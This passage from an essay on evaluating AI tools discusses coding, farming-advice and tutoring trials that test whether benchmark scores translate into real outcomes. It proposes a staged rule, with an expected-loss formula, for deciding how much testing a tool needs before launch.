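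A trial in India could measure the gap between benchmark scores and results in use more directly. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT company to weaker AI, stronger AI or no AI for a day of programming. The models also attempted every task alone. Each participant received half the tasks as formal instructions and half as interviews with a client who couldn't program. The trial can therefore test the task assumption that instructions are tidy together with decision mediation. But the researchers removed tasks that the strongest model solved at its first attempt, so the models' scores will probably be lower than on ordinary work. The trial's registry entry lists no results.

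The sandbox argument holds when tests cover everything that matters about a program and nobody has to review or maintain it, but not for an assistant meant to make developers more productive.

### Advice for farmers

A farming chatbot depends on its users much as a medical one does. It recommends a treatment for a crop disease, the farmer decides whether to use it, and the result appears weeks or months later. Digital Green's FarmerChat has results for the first three levels of the Playbook but not yet for the fourth, impact.

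| Assumption | Type | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions resemble farmers' questions | Task | Experts review real chats, but the benchmark still needs more crops, places and languages |
| The model does as well with speech and photographs as with text | Task | No published comparison in Digital Green's account |
| Farmers act on the advice | Outcome | About seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey said they had |
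| Acting on it improves harvests or income | Outcome | RCTs in progress |

Even the first three levels are unfinished. The Center for Global Development reports that extra training helped with some crops much more than with others. With average recall above 0.5, the model may still miss nearly half of the correct responses. Recall also doesn't count wrong advice given alongside the right advice.

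The survey is similarly limited, because farmers who say they acted on the advice may have applied it incorrectly or planned to do the same thing anyway. It also covered only FarmerChat users. Women make up 35% of users, and interviews suggest that low trust keeps others away, so a benefit among current users might not extend to non-users.

Digital Green is running the RCTs with the International Food Policy Research Institute and the University of Bordeaux. The trials will need at least one growing season to measure harvests, and may need more because advice that works in a wet year could fail in a drought.

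### Tutoring

A tutoring chatbot can answer every question correctly and still teach very little, because pupils have to do the learning themselves. A more accurate model could reduce learning by giving pupils less reason to think. An evaluator therefore has to measure what pupils can do without the tool as well as with it.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes several randomised trials that measured both people's performance with AI and its effect on their skills. In a trial by Fan and colleagues, 117 people wrote essays, and those who used ChatGPT got significantly better scores. But the researchers found no difference in how much the two groups learned or how well they applied it elsewhere. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, people did better while they had AI help but worse than the unassisted group once they lost it. Their scores were then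 0.42 standard deviations lower, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the unassisted group to about the 34th percentile.

Professionals can also learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin studied software engineers learning to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish their tasks significantly faster. A company that measured only finished code would have missed the difference in learning.

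Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). They randomly gave some students AI during a study session, then tested everyone without it. The students who'd had AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, about a quarter of what the other students had gained from the session. A smaller benefit remained a week later. However, students who'd had AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, so cheating may explain some of the initial difference.

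How people used the AI may explain why the trials had different results. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains were mostly among students who asked for explanations, while those who had the AI write text lost their gains once they no longer had the AI. In the trials with 1,222 participants, most of the harm was among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. But participants chose how to use the AI, and keener students may have preferred explanations. A developer could test this by randomly assigning students to a tutor that gives only hints or to one that also gives solutions.

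| Assumption | Type | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils ask for explanations, not finished answers | Task | False for many users, and those who wanted finished answers tended to learn less |
| Better work with the tool means more learning | Outcome | False in several trials |
| The learning lasts | Outcome | A smaller gain after one week in one trial |

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people's scores while using AI overestimated how well they later did alone. Without AI, people who had asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The researchers randomly varied the cost of help, but participants decided whether to ask for it, so the difference may reflect weaker participants asking more often.

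Even a trial as short as Medly's four weeks can easily include a test that pupils take without the tutor, so a tutor's developer has little excuse for reporting only how well pupils do with it.

### A rule for how far to go

The rule below is an inference from these cases and the health trials. Raman and colleagues don't propose it, and nobody has tested it. It assumes that every evaluator compares the benchmark with the planned use and tests the model under realistic conditions, which are the steps that need the fewest resources.

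1. If nobody has to act on the output and the tests measure the real result, stop there.
2. If someone does, the result appears soon, and mistakes are cheap and reversible, run a short randomised comparison with people who don't have the tool. This can happen after launch.
3. If mistakes are cheap and reversible but the result is slow to appear, run a behavioural study before launch and follow some of the users until the result is known.
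4. If mistakes are costly or hard to undo, complete all the stages before most people get the tool. This applies even when the model acts alone, because a good score may still not lead to a good result.

| Use | Does a person act on the output? | When does the result appear? | What do mistakes cost? | How far to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting data files, with complete tests | No | At once | Little, if the original files remain | Realistic tests |
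| Coding assistant | Yes | Days for speed, longer for upkeep | Usually little before release | Short trial |
| Maths tutor | Yes | Weeks | Lost learning, which pupils can often make up | Short trial with an unaided test |
| Farming adviser | Yes | A season or more | Perhaps a family's harvest | All the stages |
| Medical chatbot for patients | Yes | Days to years | Perhaps a life | All the stages |

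The same tool can belong in different rows, depending on its use. A developer can easily undo a faulty change to a company's internal website, but a fault in an insulin pump's software could kill someone before anyone notices it.

The number of people who use a tool before anyone notices a problem also matters. Let $p$ be the chance that the tool does harm on average, $N$ the number of people who use it before anyone notices, and $h$ the average lasting loss per person. The expected loss from launching without a trial is then roughly

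$$p \times N \times h$$

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a farming chatbot costs its users an average of $5 each. If 1.6 million farmers use it before anyone notices, the expected loss is $400,000. If the harm became obvious after 30,000 farmers had used it, the expected loss would be $7,500, and an expensive trial would be harder to justify. A small $h$ isn't enough to show that mistakes do little harm, because the average can be small even if a few families lose everything.

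The calculation leaves out what people lose by waiting for a tool that works. If the chatbot is much more likely to help than to harm, withholding it from all farmers could harm them more than it protects them. Running the trial during a gradual launch reduces that harm, because some farmers get the chatbot straight away.

Small organisations may object that they can't afford the fourth option. For *How AI evaluation works in practice*, Fuletra and You (2026) interviewed teams building AI tools for health care, public services and the courts. Many such organisations struggle to run trials that last several years while they are still developing a product, so they rely on proxies such as whether patients take their medicine. A team in this position can narrow what the tool does. For example, a farming chatbot could answer questions about planting dates and pass questions about pesticides to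 an expert.

The rule also doesn't determine which stage comes first. Fuletra and You found that teams began with whatever could most easily make the project fail. Cliniva, a women's health provider, took an early chatbot straight to its users because it first needed to know whether they would want it. That makes sense for a small supervised test, but users' enthusiasm wouldn't justify skipping the later stages for medical advice.

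*Evaluating Maia* (Klinger, 2025) describes a more gradual plan for a chatbot that advises small businesses. Klinger reads chat logs for up to two hours a day, tracks how many people use the chatbot and asks whether it helps them. He intends to run RCTs once the product is good enough and has enough users. This plan suits marketing advice, which an owner can try for a week and drop. Advice to take out a large loan would need a trial much earlier, because the owner may have to repay the money for years.

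Raman and colleagues propose extending their procedure to finance and law, where decisions also affect people or markets, but they do not specify what changes each field would need.
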